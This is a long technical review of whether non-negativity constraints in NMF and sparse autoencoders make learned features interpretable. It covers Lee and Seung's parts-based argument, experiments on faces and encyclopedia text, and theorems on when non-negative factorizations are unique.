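# Do Non-Negative Coefficients Make Learned Features Easier for People to Understand?

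## The claim, its terms and the 1999 argument for it

Many methods in statistics and machine learning describe each item in a collection as a weighted sum of patterns learned from that collection. For example, they can describe a photograph of a face as a sum of image patterns, an encyclopedia article as a mixture of topics, and the internal state of a language model as a mixture of directions. Some of these methods allow both positive and negative weights, while others require every weight to be zero or above. The best known method with this restriction is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller tables that also have no negative entries.

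The usual reason for banning negative weights is that patterns that only add to one another behave like parts of a whole, which makes them easier for people to understand. Daniel Lee of Bell Labs and Sebastian Seung of MIT made this argument famous in a 1999 paper in *Nature*. In MIT News' *Algorithm mimics brain's ability to learn complex object parts* (1999), Lee illustrated it with Mr. Potato Head, a toy whose few parts let a child build a huge variety of heads. Mathematicians had already studied such factorizations for decades. According to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018), the *Nature* paper's case for interpretability brought nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) wide attention.

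### A weighted sum and its vocabulary

Take a picture of four pixels with brightness values (3, 3, 0, 2). One way to write it as a weighted sum is

(3, 3, 0, 2) = 3 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 0, 1).

Each of the three patterns on the right is an atom, and together they make up the dictionary. The weights 3, 0 and 2 are this picture's coefficients. For a whole collection, *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) writes Y = DA + E, where the columns of Y are the data points, D is the dictionary, A holds the coefficients and E is the error, since real data rarely fit exactly. A feature is an atom together with its coefficients over all the data, which a person might be able to name.

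A code is sparse when most of its coefficients are exactly zero for any one data point, as when a dictionary has thousands of atoms and only a few dozen are in use. Sparsity is independent of sign. A code with a single coefficient of −5 and zeros elsewhere is sparse, while a code of a thousand small positive numbers is non-negative but not sparse. In a distributed representation, each concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. At the opposite extreme, each unit stands for a single concept.

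Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply the same kind of sum to a network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing an input. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write the underlying assumption as x = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where x is an activation, b is a constant offset, the dᵢ are directions and the coefficients fᵢ are non-negative. An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder computes the coefficients by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding an offset and applying a function such as ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds everything up to rebuild the activation.

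Training reduces the squared difference between the activation and its copy while encouraging sparsity. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to encourage sparsity: a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, and a TopK rule that keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. A latent is one unit of an SAE, made up of an atom and the coefficient computed for it. ReLU produces non-negative numbers and exact zeros in a single step, which makes it easy to attribute the effects of one to the other.

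### Three readings of the claim

People who say that non-negativity makes features understandable do not all mean the same thing, and the differences decide what would count as evidence.

The strong reading of the claim is that non-negative coefficients are enough to make features understandable. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) says the constraint "ensures that the resulting components are physically interpretable". *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (2015) says that additive combination "inherently" leads to parts, and *A Generalized Deep Non-negative Matrix Factorization Approach for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) refers to an innate advantage. One clear case of non-negative coefficients with unreadable features would refute this reading.

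The moderate reading is that non-negative coefficients help, other things equal. *Finding Rule-Interpretable Non-Negative Data Representation* (2022) comes close to this when it describes non-negative factors as "often easier to understand" than factors with negative values. One or two counterexamples would not refute a claim about what is often true. Testing the moderate reading requires a comparison that changes only the sign rule, and such comparisons are rarer than one might expect.

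On the joint reading, non-negative coefficients help only when combined with sparsity or with atoms that are themselves non-negative. Patrik Hoyer's *Non-negative Sparse Coding* (2002) adds the sign constraint to the sparse coding of the 1990s, in which features could still cancel one another. *Applications of Online Nonnegative Matrix Factorization to Image and Time-Series Data* (2020) instead adds a sparsity penalty to NMF, although it also credits the ban on cancellation with "forcing" atoms to be localized. Testing the joint reading requires varying the sign constraint and the sparsity separately.

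*AbsTopK* (2025) argues instead that the constraint can do harm, because non-negative codes break a two-sided concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, into two unconnected pieces.

### One equation, three sets of constraints

Lee and Seung's argument starts from the observation that several familiar methods solve the same equation under different rules. Collect the data in a matrix V with one column per data point. For faces, each column lists the n pixel values of one image, and there are m images. Every method then looks for an approximate factorization

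V ≈ WH.

W has n rows and r columns, and its columns are the atoms, which Lee and Seung call "basis images". H has r rows and m columns, and each column holds the coefficients for one face. For a single face, the equation becomes v ≈ Wh, which is the weighted sum from the four-pixel example.

The number of atoms, r, is normally small enough that W and H together contain fewer numbers than V, so (n + m)r < nm. Lee and Seung point out in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000) that with few atoms and many faces, a good fit is possible only if the atoms capture structure that the faces share. The constraints determine which shared structure the atoms capture.

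| Method | Rule for the coefficients (H) | Rule for the atoms (W) | Atoms found in faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector quantization (VQ) | One coefficient equals 1, all others 0 | No separate rule | Whole-face prototypes |
| Principal components analysis (PCA) | Either sign; rows of H orthogonal | Either sign; atoms orthonormal | "Eigenfaces" |
| NMF | No negative entries | No negative entries | Localized pieces of faces |

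VQ represents each face with a single atom. The best atom for a group of similar faces is their average, so the dictionary fills up with typical whole faces. PCA can use every atom in every face, in any amount and with either sign. Its atoms are the directions along which the faces vary most, and they are called eigenfaces because they look like ghostly faces. NMF can also combine several atoms, but only by adding them.

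Work on neural networks still makes the same comparison. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats most unsupervised ways of extracting concepts from a network as factorizations of its activations that "only differ in their constraints". *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) compares K-means (the standard algorithm for VQ), PCA and NMF on activations, and reports that NMF gives particularly interpretable concepts even though PCA reconstructs the data better. It also finds that K-means codes are extremely sparse, NMF codes moderately sparse and PCA codes dense. The methods therefore differ in sparsity as well as sign, and the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

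The NMF algorithm starts from random non-negative numbers in W and H and repeatedly multiplies each entry by a correction factor. For squared error, the factor for an entry of H is the matching entry of WᵀV divided by the matching entry of WᵀWH, and the rule for W has the same form. These factors are non-negative, so the entries stay non-negative without a separate step to enforce the constraint. Lee and Seung proved that these updates never make the fit worse. But the updates guarantee only a local optimum, so different random starts may produce different atoms.

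### Why cancellation hides the meaning of an atom

The step from "only addition" to "understandable" runs through cancellation. Here is the four-pixel picture again, this time with a signed dictionary whose atoms are orthogonal to one another, as PCA requires:

(3, 3, 0, 2) = 2 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 1 × (1, 1, −1, −1) − 1 × (0, 0, 1, −1).

The sum is correct and again uses three atoms, but the third pixel is black only because of cancellation. The atom (1, 1, 1, 1) adds 2 units of light there, and the other two atoms each subtract 1. Someone who learns that the picture contains "two of (1, 1, 1, 1)" therefore learns very little about the third pixel, which also depends on everything else in the sum. Eigenfaces have the same problem on a larger scale, because the dark patches of some may cancel the bright patches of others in the finished face. Lee and Seung write that eigenfaces enter sums with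 "complex cancellations between positive and negative numbers", and that many individual eigenfaces therefore lack intuitive meaning.

If neither factor can contain negative numbers, no atom can remove light that another has added. The atom (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes useless for this picture, since any positive amount of it would light a pixel that has to stay black. Across thousands of faces, the same constraint means that an atom can be bright only where the faces that use it are bright. Pixels that tend to light up together, because they belong to the same nose or the same cheek, therefore end up in the same atom. Lee and Seung call this coactivation and use it to explain how parts emerge from unlabelled data. The constraint also explains why NMF produces zeros without a sparsity penalty. Atoms are dark over most of the image, and the coefficients are zero for atoms that don't fit a given face.

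The argument requires both the atoms and the coefficients to be non-negative. Reversing the last atom of the signed dictionary to (0, 0, −1, 1) changes the same picture's coefficients to 2, 1 and 1, which are all positive, but the third pixel is still black because of the same cancellation. In the formula that Bolik and colleagues give for SAEs, the coefficients are non-negative but the directions may have negative entries. The 1999 argument therefore does not apply to SAEs as it stands.

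Lee and Seung also had a biological motive. A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, and excitatory synapses do not become inhibitory. They proposed that these one-sided limits may help the brain develop parts-based representations. Their proposal concerns how brains learn and does not settle whether a person looking at an NMF atom will understand it.

### Faces and an encyclopedia

The face experiment used 2,429 frontal views, hand-aligned on a grid of 19 × 19 pixels, so each face was a column of 361 numbers. Lee and Seung used each method to learn 49 basis images. With 49 basis images, W and H together hold 136,710 numbers against 876,869 in V, a compression of more than six to one. For PCA they kept the 49 directions of largest variance, for VQ they ran k-means from a random start, and for NMF they ran 500 rounds of the updates.

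Lee and Seung printed the three dictionaries side by side. The VQ atoms are whole faces, and some of the PCA atoms resemble distorted whole faces. The NMF atoms are small bright regions, including several versions of mouths and noses that differ in position and shape, and each face uses only some of these atoms. They add that the exact measure of error matters less than the constraints, since a squared-error version gave similar pictures.

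For text, they counted how often each of 15,276 words appeared in each of 30,991 articles of the Grolier encyclopedia, after removing the 430 most common words, and factorized the table with r = 200. Each atom is a list of word frequencies, which they call a semantic feature. One has "supreme", "court", "constitutional" and "justice" among its eight top words; another has "president", "senate", "congress" and "elected". The article on the Constitution of the United States has large coefficients for both features and zero for two others they show, one about plants and one about disease.

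The most striking result is that NMF separated two senses of the word "lead" using only word counts. The word ranks high in two features, appearing with "metal", "copper" and "steel" in one and with "person", "rules" and "law" in the other. Lee and Seung argue that PCA suits text badly because its representations are dense, using every feature for every document, and because it allows negative amounts of a topic. They did not print PCA or VQ features for the encyclopedia alongside the NMF features, so readers cannot weigh these two objections against each other.

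These results establish less about the sign of the coefficients than the pictures suggest. Moving from PCA to NMF changes the sign of the coefficients, but it also changes the sign of the atoms, the orthogonality rule and, as a consequence, the sparsity. The 1999 argument is that non-negativity produces parts and that parts are easier to understand. VQ casts doubt on the first step because it satisfies both of NMF's sign constraints and still yields whole faces. Its coefficients are zeros and a single one, and its atoms are averages of non-negative images. Parts appear only when the method can also combine atoms freely. VQ casts doubt on the second step too, because a typical whole face is easy to recognize.

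Independent components analysis (ICA), a relative of PCA that looks for statistically independent components, shows that local atoms do not require non-negativity. Lee and Seung mention a version of ICA that makes the basis images independent and allows negative numbers, and its atoms do not cover the whole face. They object, fairly, that each face then needs all of the atoms in cancelling combinations. The sign constraint matters in this case because it preserves the link between an atom and the faces that contain it.

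An earlier paper, Lee and Seung's *Unsupervised Learning by Convex and Conic Coding* (1997), offers a cleaner comparison because two of its codes differ only in whether coefficients may be negative. Both codes model handwritten digits on a 16 × 16 grid with 25 atoms per digit, keep the atoms' pixel values between 0 and 1, and require the coefficients to sum to one. The "affine" code, which is essentially PCA, allows negative coefficients, while the "convex" code excludes them. The affine atoms for the digit 2 had no obvious interpretation, but the convex atoms looked like templates of a 2 and were less blurred than those of VQ.

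That supports the moderate reading, at least where the atoms are non-negative too. However, the convex atoms are whole digits, so the sign rule made them legible without making them parts. Lee and Seung also supply a rival explanation, that the gain may come from having fewer equivalent answers rather than from the absence of subtraction. Any 25 independent points from the affine space rebuild the images equally well, so there was little reason for the particular 25 to be meaningful, and non-negativity removed most of that freedom.

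Their "conic" code drops the rule that coefficients sum to one and keeps only the sign rule, which makes it the direct forerunner of NMF. Its atoms looked like pen strokes, as the parts argument predicts, but as the number of atoms grew, the strokes shrank to individual pixels. A dictionary of single pixels satisfies every non-negativity constraint and involves no cancellation, but a person can learn nothing about digits from it. With 25 atoms per digit, the conic code was also less accurate than PCA at recognizing digits, misclassifying 138 of 2,007 test images compared with PCA's 111.

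### What Lee and Seung did not claim

Later authors often cite the 1999 paper for the strong reading. Its abstract supports that reading by attributing the parts to the constraints, "because they allow only additive, not subtractive, combinations", though the claims in the body of the paper are more careful.

Lee and Seung warn that NMF's success with faces and topics does not mean it can learn parts from any collection. Their exceptions are objects photographed from extremely different viewpoints and highly articulated objects, whose pieces move against one another. The faces had been aligned by hand, which matters because the coactivation of pixels reveals a nose only if the nose stays in roughly the same place from one image to the next. They expect harder collections to require models with several layers of hidden variables. Non-negativity constraints may help such models find parts,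 but Lee and Seung "do not claim that they are sufficient in themselves". *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (Hoyer, 2004) later described a data set on which plain NMF gives global atoms.

Lee and Seung also write that "sparseness in both the basis and encodings is crucial for a parts-based representation", where "encodings" are the columns of coefficients. In their experiments, the sign constraints produced this sparsity without a penalty to enforce it, which may be why readers remember the constraints and forget the sparsity. Taken literally, the paper supports the joint reading, in which the coefficients and atoms are both non-negative and both sparse.

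Lee and Seung did not test whether people understood NMF atoms. They say that the atoms "correspond better with intuitive notions of the parts of faces", and their evidence is a printed grid of images and some lists of words. The pictures are persuasive, and readers can check the impression for themselves, but nobody outside the project was asked to name an atom, match it to a face or predict where it would appear.

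### Presence and amount

A non-negative coefficient is either zero or a positive amount, so the explanation people often give, that a feature is either present or absent, leaves out how much of the feature is present. In a worked example from the American Mathematical Society column *Non-negative Matrix Factorizations*, the five largest weights in the reconstruction of a face are 0.70, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.48. Each weight is the amount of one atom that goes into the face.

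A code that recorded only whether each atom was present would need coefficients of 0 or 1. Lee and Seung considered such a code in 1997 but rejected it because finding the best one is an integer programming problem, which is quite inefficient to solve. Continuous values made the computation tractable and allowed intermediate cases between atoms. But *Finding Rule-Interpretable Non-Negative Data Representation* notes that even sparse non-negative factors can be hard to understand because they contain real numbers, and it points to a variant of NMF with binary atoms.

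Work on SAEs is loose in the same way. Peng and colleagues define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, although the values are graded. Bolik and colleagues tested the on-off description literally. They counted a latent as active whenever its coefficient exceeded zero, reduced each word to its set of active latents, and measured how much the sets for different words overlapped. In most categories, the overlaps had almost no correlation with how typical people consider each member (a robin, for example, is considered a more typical bird than a penguin). The overlaps also recovered the boundaries between categories no better than the raw activations did.

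They also put adjectives in front of nouns. If latents were parts, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Instead they found a substantial mismatch between how much people judge a concept to have changed and how much the set of active latents changes. In artificial data built from known directions, sufficiently wide SAEs did combine their latents this way. Because the measure leaves out the coefficients' sizes, the results are evidence against treating SAE codes as lists of present and absent concepts. They don't show how closely a measure that included the sizes would have matched people's judgements.

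## Mathematical results on when non-negative factors are unique

Lee and Seung's digit experiments suggested that non-negativity may help simply by leaving fewer equivalent solutions. If many dictionaries fit the same data equally well, the one an algorithm returns depends on its random start and may not show the real parts. Mathematicians call a factorization identifiable, or essentially unique, when the data and the constraints determine it up to the order and scale of the atoms. Listing the nose before the mouth, or doubling an atom and halving its coefficients, changes nothing of substance.

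Uniqueness matters more for some purposes than for others. In *Theorems on Positive Data*, Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008) distinguish people who believe that the factors describe something in nature from people who only want a model that captures what interests them. A second, equally good answer may not trouble someone who wants a compact summary, but it is a serious problem for someone who names an atom "nose" and believes it comes from the faces rather than from the algorithm's random starting point. According to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, Paatero and colleagues conjectured as early as 1994 that NMF works well because its answer is unique under realistic conditions. Later theorems confirmed the conjecture, but the conditions are demanding.

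### The matrix that connects equivalent answers

Suppose that V = WH exactly, with r atoms. Take any invertible matrix Q with r rows and r columns. Since QQ⁻¹ is the identity matrix, it can go between the two factors without changing their product:

V = WH = W(QQ⁻¹)H = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H).

WQ is a new dictionary whose atoms are mixtures of the old ones, and Q⁻¹H contains the matching coefficients. The new pair of factors has the same product as the old pair, so both fit the data equally well. If both factors may have entries of either sign, every invertible Q gives a valid factorization.

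Non-negativity removes every Q for which WQ or Q⁻¹H has a negative entry. To find which Q remain, Laurberg and colleagues use an older lemma that a non-negative matrix has a non-negative inverse only if it is a scaled permutation, with exactly one positive entry in each row and column. Suppose Q and Q⁻¹ are both non-negative and row i of Q has positive entries in columns j and k. The off-diagonal entries of QQ⁻¹ must be zero, and a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is, so rows j and k of Q⁻¹ can be non-zero only in column i. One of these rows is then a multiple of the other, which is impossible in an invertible matrix.

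A scaled permutation only reorders and rescales the atoms, so a factorization that differs in any other way needs a negative entry in Q or Q⁻¹. Whether such a Q is allowed depends on the zeros in W and H. If a row of W has a single positive entry, the same row of WQ is a positive multiple of one row of Q. Since WQ must be non-negative, that row of Q must be non-negative too. Zeros in H restrict Q⁻¹ in the same way.

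### A worked example with two pixels

Take two pictures of two pixels each, (2, 1) and (1, 2). One exact factorization uses the coordinate axes as atoms:

(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)
(1, 2) = 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1).

Another uses the pictures themselves:

(2, 1) = 1 × (2, 1) + 0 × (1, 2)
(1, 2) = 0 × (2, 1) + 1 × (1, 2).

Both factorizations satisfy every non-negativity constraint. The matrix Q that takes the axes to the pictures has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Despite the negative entries in the inverse, multiplying the first factorization's coefficients by it gives no negative coefficients, because the original coefficients are all large enough. There are also infinitely many factorizations between these two. For any t from 0 to 1/2, the atoms (1, t) and (t, 1) reproduce both pictures with non-negative coefficients.

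If the collection also contains the pictures (1, 0) and (0, 1), the axes are the only dictionary that still works. The atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2) fail because they can produce (1, 0) only as 2/3 of the first minus 1/3 of the second. Every other dictionary fails too. The second pixel of (1, 0) is black, and non-negative terms cannot cancel, so any atom that contributes to this picture must also be black there. One atom must therefore be a multiple of (1, 0), and by the same reasoning the other must be a multiple of (0, 1).

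If we add only (1, 0) to the collection, one atom is fixed, but the other can point in any direction from (0, 1) to (1, 2). Some atoms can therefore be unique even when others are not. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) develops conditions for such cases.

Geometrically, each picture in the example is a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. The non-negative combinations of the atoms form a cone, which in two dimensions is a wedge with its tip at the origin. The data lie inside this cone because the coefficients are non-negative, and the cone lies inside the non-negative orthant, where no coordinate is below zero, because the atoms are non-negative. NMF therefore amounts to finding a cone with r edges that fits between the data and the boundary of the orthant. The first two pictures leave room on both sides, so the edges can move. The two added pictures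 lie on the boundary, which leaves the edges no room to move.

*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) uses this geometry to show that non-negative coefficients alone never give a unique answer, because any cone that contains the data fits inside a wider one. Requiring non-negative atoms as well limits how wide the cone can be. But the answer is still not unique if every pixel is strictly positive in every picture, because the data then lie away from the walls of the non-negative region, and the cone formed by the axes can shrink slightly and still contain them.

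### Donoho and Stodden's conditions

Donoho and Stodden then asked when NMF recovers the parts used to build a collection of images. They considered images with P parts, each of which can take A positions, and treated every part in every position as a separate atom. Their conditions are as follows.

1. Each image is a sum of these A × P atoms, with non-negative atoms and non-negative coefficients.
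2. Each atom has at least one pixel that it lights and no other atom does. They call this separability.
3. The collection contains all Aᴾ images, so that the parts appear in every combination of positions.

According to the theorem, a factorization with A × P atoms must then recover the original atoms, up to order and scale. The third condition matters because parts that always move together look like one part. If a figure always raised both arms together, a single atom showing both raised arms would fit as well as two separate atoms.

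To test the theory, they built Swimmer, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images. Each shows a stick figure with a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb can take four positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 images and 16 atoms for the limbs. Lee and Seung's published code found all 16, but several also contained a faint image of the torso.

The torso violates the conditions for uniqueness because it appears in every image. Every image uses exactly one of the four left-arm atoms, so adding a faint torso to all four adds the same faint torso to every image. The whole torso could therefore go on the left-arm atoms, on the atoms for any other limb, or be shared among all the limbs, without changing any reconstructed image. All of these dictionaries are non-negative, so the sign constraint does not rule out any of them.

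The theorem as stated also claims slightly too much. Laurberg and colleagues give this table, which has two exact factorizations with four atoms:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Image 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One dictionary consists of the four single pixels and the other of the four whole images. Laurberg and colleagues use the table to show that two factorizations need not be connected by any Q when there are more atoms than the rank of the data. Here there are four atoms and the rank is three. The table also satisfies Donoho and Stodden's three conditions, yet whole images work as well as parts. It meets the conditions because pixels 1 and 4 can stand for one part in two positions, pixels 2 and 3 can stand for another part, and the four rows are all the possible combinations.

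The proof fails at a step that needs A × P − 1 linearly independent images on each face of the cone. With two or more parts, there cannot be that many, because every image shows exactly one position of every part. For Swimmer, the rival factorization that uses whole images as atoms is ruled out, since it would need 256 atoms and only 16 are allowed. The experiment is good evidence that NMF can find the limbs. Laurberg and colleagues later proved a uniqueness theorem that has linear independence as one of its conditions.

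### Pure data points and well-spread ones

Later work applies separability to either factor. The coefficients are separable if, for each atom, some data point uses only that atom. In satellite images, this means each material on the ground has a pixel that contains only that material. The atoms are separable if each has a nonzero entry where all other atoms have zero. For topics, such an entry is an "anchor word", which occurs in only one topic.

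If both factors are separable, they are unique up to permutation and scaling. The single-entry rows of W make Q non-negative and the single-entry columns of H make Q⁻¹ non-negative, so by the lemma Q must be a scaled permutation. But *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* calls this requirement rather strong and notes that most data sets do not meet it.

*Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami, 2014) assumes well-spread data points instead of pure ones. The r coefficients of each data point form a vector x. These vectors are "sufficiently scattered" if they meet two requirements, and one is that the cone they span contains the round "ice-cream cone".

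C = {x : x₁ + x₂ + … + xᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) × ‖x‖},

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. This cone surrounds the diagonal of the orthant and just touches each of its walls. In addition, no rotated or reflected copy of the orthant, apart from the orthant itself, may contain all the coefficient vectors. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) calls this extra requirement a mild one that data typically meet whenever they meet the first. If the columns of H and the rows of W are both sufficiently scattered, and r equals the rank of V, the exact factorization is unique.

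The reason is a trade-off between the two factors. A change of dictionary can rotate the coefficient vectors, spread them out or pull them together. If they are already well spread, rotating them or spreading them further moves some of them out of the non-negative orthant, which makes a coefficient negative. Pulling them together spreads out the rows of W by a corresponding amount, which makes an entry of W negative instead.

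An example from Laurberg and colleagues shows how much weaker this condition is than separability. They used three atoms and six data points, with coefficients 1, α and 0 in each of the six possible orders, so no data point is pure. They gave W the same structure. The factorization is unique with α = 0.3, but not with α = 0.5 or 0.7. At α = 0.3, the smallest entry of the resulting 6 × 6 table is 0.09, so strictly positive data can have a unique factorization when there are fewer atoms than pixels.

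The change comes at α = 0.5 because of the shape of the ice-cream cone. With three atoms, the cone extends to vectors whose largest coefficient is two thirds of the total. The largest share in (1, α, 0) is 1/(1 + α), which is at least two thirds only when α is at most 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the data still span the cone, but they also fit inside a second, reflected copy of the orthant, which gives the other answer.

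Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard, so it is impractical on a large data set. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* reports simulations in which randomly generated coefficients are very likely to be sufficiently scattered if each atom is absent from r − 1 data points. With 49 atoms, each would need to be missing from only 48 of the faces. Zeros in real data do not occur at random, so the simulations are only a rough guide.

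Uniqueness under the sign constraints alone requires zeros in both W and H. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) says that coefficients typically meet the scattering condition because they are sparse, but that atoms often fail it in imaging, recommender systems and the analysis of satellite spectra. For example, a material that reflects some light at every wavelength has a spectrum without zeros.

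*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* reports a simulation that varies the share of zeros in the atoms while keeping all factors non-negative. Fu and colleagues generated data from known factors, always with about 35 percent zeros in the coefficients. When the atoms also had about 35 percent zeros, plain NMF recovered the coefficients with a mean squared error of 0.000013 for three atoms and 0.0014 for fifteen. When the atoms had no zeros, the errors rose to 0.0077 and 0.13. Both settings satisfy every sign constraint, so the difference comes from the zeros. This is direct evidence against the strong reading of the claim, at least for recovering the true factors.

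Adding another criterion can restore uniqueness. Minimum-volume methods choose the dictionary whose atoms enclose the least volume among all those that fit the data. When each data point's coefficients sum to one, uniqueness requires only that the coefficients be sufficiently scattered, and the atoms may be dense or even contain negative numbers. In the simulation with dense atoms, such a method cut the error for three atoms from 0.0077 to 0.000028. Plain NMF already had the sign constraints, so the improvement came from the volume criterion.

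Real data also contain noise, so uniqueness would be of little use if the slightest error destroyed it. Laurberg and colleagues proved that when the noise-free factorization is unique, sufficiently small noise causes only small errors in the factors. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) studies the effect of noise on minimum-volume methods. It replaces the ice-cream cone in the sufficiently scattered condition with a slightly wider one, which leaves some margin for noise.

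### Independent non-negative sources

Another approach to uniqueness, independent component analysis, assumes that the coefficients are statistically independent hidden sources, such as instruments recorded by several microphones. Plumbley (2002), in *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis*, added the assumptions that the sources are non-negative and "well grounded", meaning that each has a positive probability of taking values arbitrarily close to zero.

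The method first whitens the data, applying a linear transformation that makes the components uncorrelated with equal variance. It does not subtract the mean, because that would make non-negative sources partly negative. After whitening, the data are a rotated version of the sources. By Plumbley's theorem, a further rotation recovers the sources, up to order and scale, if and only if its outputs are never negative.

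The earlier lemma explains why. The inverse of a rotation matrix is its transpose, so a non-negative rotation matrix has a non-negative inverse and must be a permutation. If the whitened data are still mixed, the matrix that connects the sources to the outputs must therefore contain a negative number. Because the sources are independent and well grounded, some data points will have a sizeable value for the source that this number multiplies and values close to zero for all the others. One of the outputs is then negative, which shows that the sources are still mixed. *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search* (Oja and Plumbley, 2004) uses this result in an algorithm that rotates the data step by step and is guaranteed to find the sources.

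The theorem places no sign constraint on the patterns that the sources multiply, so its result depends mainly on the coefficients being non-negative. But it also assumes that the sources are independent, a strong assumption that parts often violate. Donoho and Stodden point out that a limb in one position cannot also be in another, so the 16 coefficients of Swimmer are not independent.

### Why a sign constraint produces exact zeros

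Every uniqueness condition so far depends on zeros, and Lee and Seung's experiments produced them without a sparsity penalty. The mechanism is easiest to see with a fixed dictionary. For one data point v, find the coefficients h that minimize ½‖v − Wh‖² while keeping every entry of h at or above zero. Let e = v − Wh be the part of v that the sum leaves unexplained. Raising the coefficient of atom wᵢ by a tiny amount reduces the error if wᵢ · e is positive and increases it if wᵢ · e is negative. At the best solution, each coefficient must therefore satisfy one of two conditions:

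- If hᵢ > 0, the coefficient could move either way, so wᵢ · e = 0.
- If hᵢ = 0, the coefficient could only rise, so wᵢ · e ≤ 0 is enough.

Without the sign constraint, wᵢ · e must equal zero for every atom, and a coefficient is exactly zero only by coincidence. With the constraint, a coefficient stays at zero for a range of values of wᵢ · e, those for which the fit would improve if the coefficient could become negative.

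In the two-pixel example, where the atoms are (2, 1) and (1, 2), coefficients of 2/3 and −1/3 reproduce the picture (1, 0) exactly. Under the sign constraint, the best coefficients are 0.4 and 0. They give the reconstruction (0.8, 0.4), which leaves an error of e = (0.2, −0.4). The product of e with (2, 1) is 0, and its product with (1, 2) is −0.6, so both conditions hold.

However, the constraint does not guarantee a sparse code. The picture (3, 3) equals (2, 1) + (1, 2), so both of its coefficients are positive. If a dictionary's atoms are linearly independent, any data point strictly inside their cone has a positive coefficient for every atom. Some coefficients are zero when the data point is on the surface of the cone or outside it.

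A sparsity penalty produces zeros differently. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, a signed coefficient stays at zero whenever wᵢ · e lies between −λ and λ. Requiring coefficients to be non-negative removes the lower limit, so the coefficient stays at zero whenever wᵢ · e is at most λ. The zeros from a sparse autoencoder's ReLU need not give the best fit, because the encoder does not solve this minimization problem for each input.

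### When a non-negative sparse code is unique

The Q argument requires the number of atoms to be no greater than the rank of the data. Many sparse methods use far more atoms than the data have dimensions, and then even a known dictionary can represent one data point in many ways. For example, with the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the picture (2, 2) can be written as twice the third atom or as twice the first plus twice the second. But the picture (3, 0) has only one non-negative code, because its second pixel is black, which rules out every atom except the first.

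*A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* (Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky, 2008) gives a general condition for this kind of uniqueness. If all the atoms lie strictly on one side of a flat surface through the origin, and a data point has a sufficiently sparse non-negative code, that code is the only non-negative one. How sparse it has to be depends on the dictionary's coherence, a measure of how similar its atoms are to one another. The picture (2, 2) has more than one non-negative code, even though its shortest code uses a single atom, because that atom is so similar to the other two that they can replace it.

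*A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) states that uniqueness is impossible without the one-sidedness condition. If the atoms do not all lie strictly on one side, some non-negative combination of them, with at least one positive coefficient, sums to zero, and adding it to a code doesn't change the result. The simplest case is an antipodal pair, two atoms that point in opposite directions. Raising both coefficients by 5 doesn't change the sum. Non-negative atoms always satisfy the condition, but atoms with negative entries may not.

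A unique non-negative code also never uses more atoms than the data have dimensions, so any other coefficients must be zero. If it used more, those atoms would be linearly dependent, and their coefficients could shift slightly without changing the result or becoming negative. All of these results take the dictionary as given, so they show when the coefficients are determined but not whether the atoms are the right ones.

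### Unique factors and nameable ones

*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* offers the most direct evidence that uniqueness helps readers. It compares the top words of five topics that two methods found in 1,683 news articles. AnchorFree, which has a uniqueness guarantee under mild conditions, found topics that clearly match five news stories, including a strike at General Motors and a space shuttle mission. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model with no known uniqueness guarantee, spread the words of a White House scandal over several topics. LDA also describes documents as non-negative mixtures of non-negative topics, so the sign constraint did not keep its topics separate. However, the comparison is a single table of words with no human ratings, and the two methods differ in more than their guarantees.

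A unique atom can also be meaningless to a person. PCA's atoms, ordered by variance, are usually unique up to sign, but Lee and Seung found many eigenfaces unintuitive. In the two-pixel example, the unique dictionary consists of single pixels. Lee and Seung's pen strokes also shrank to single pixels as the number of atoms grew. Even NMF's success with Swimmer depends on what counts as a part. Donoho and Stodden describe the figure as having four moving parts, but NMF returns 16 atoms, and the factorization does not record that four of them show the same arm in different positions.

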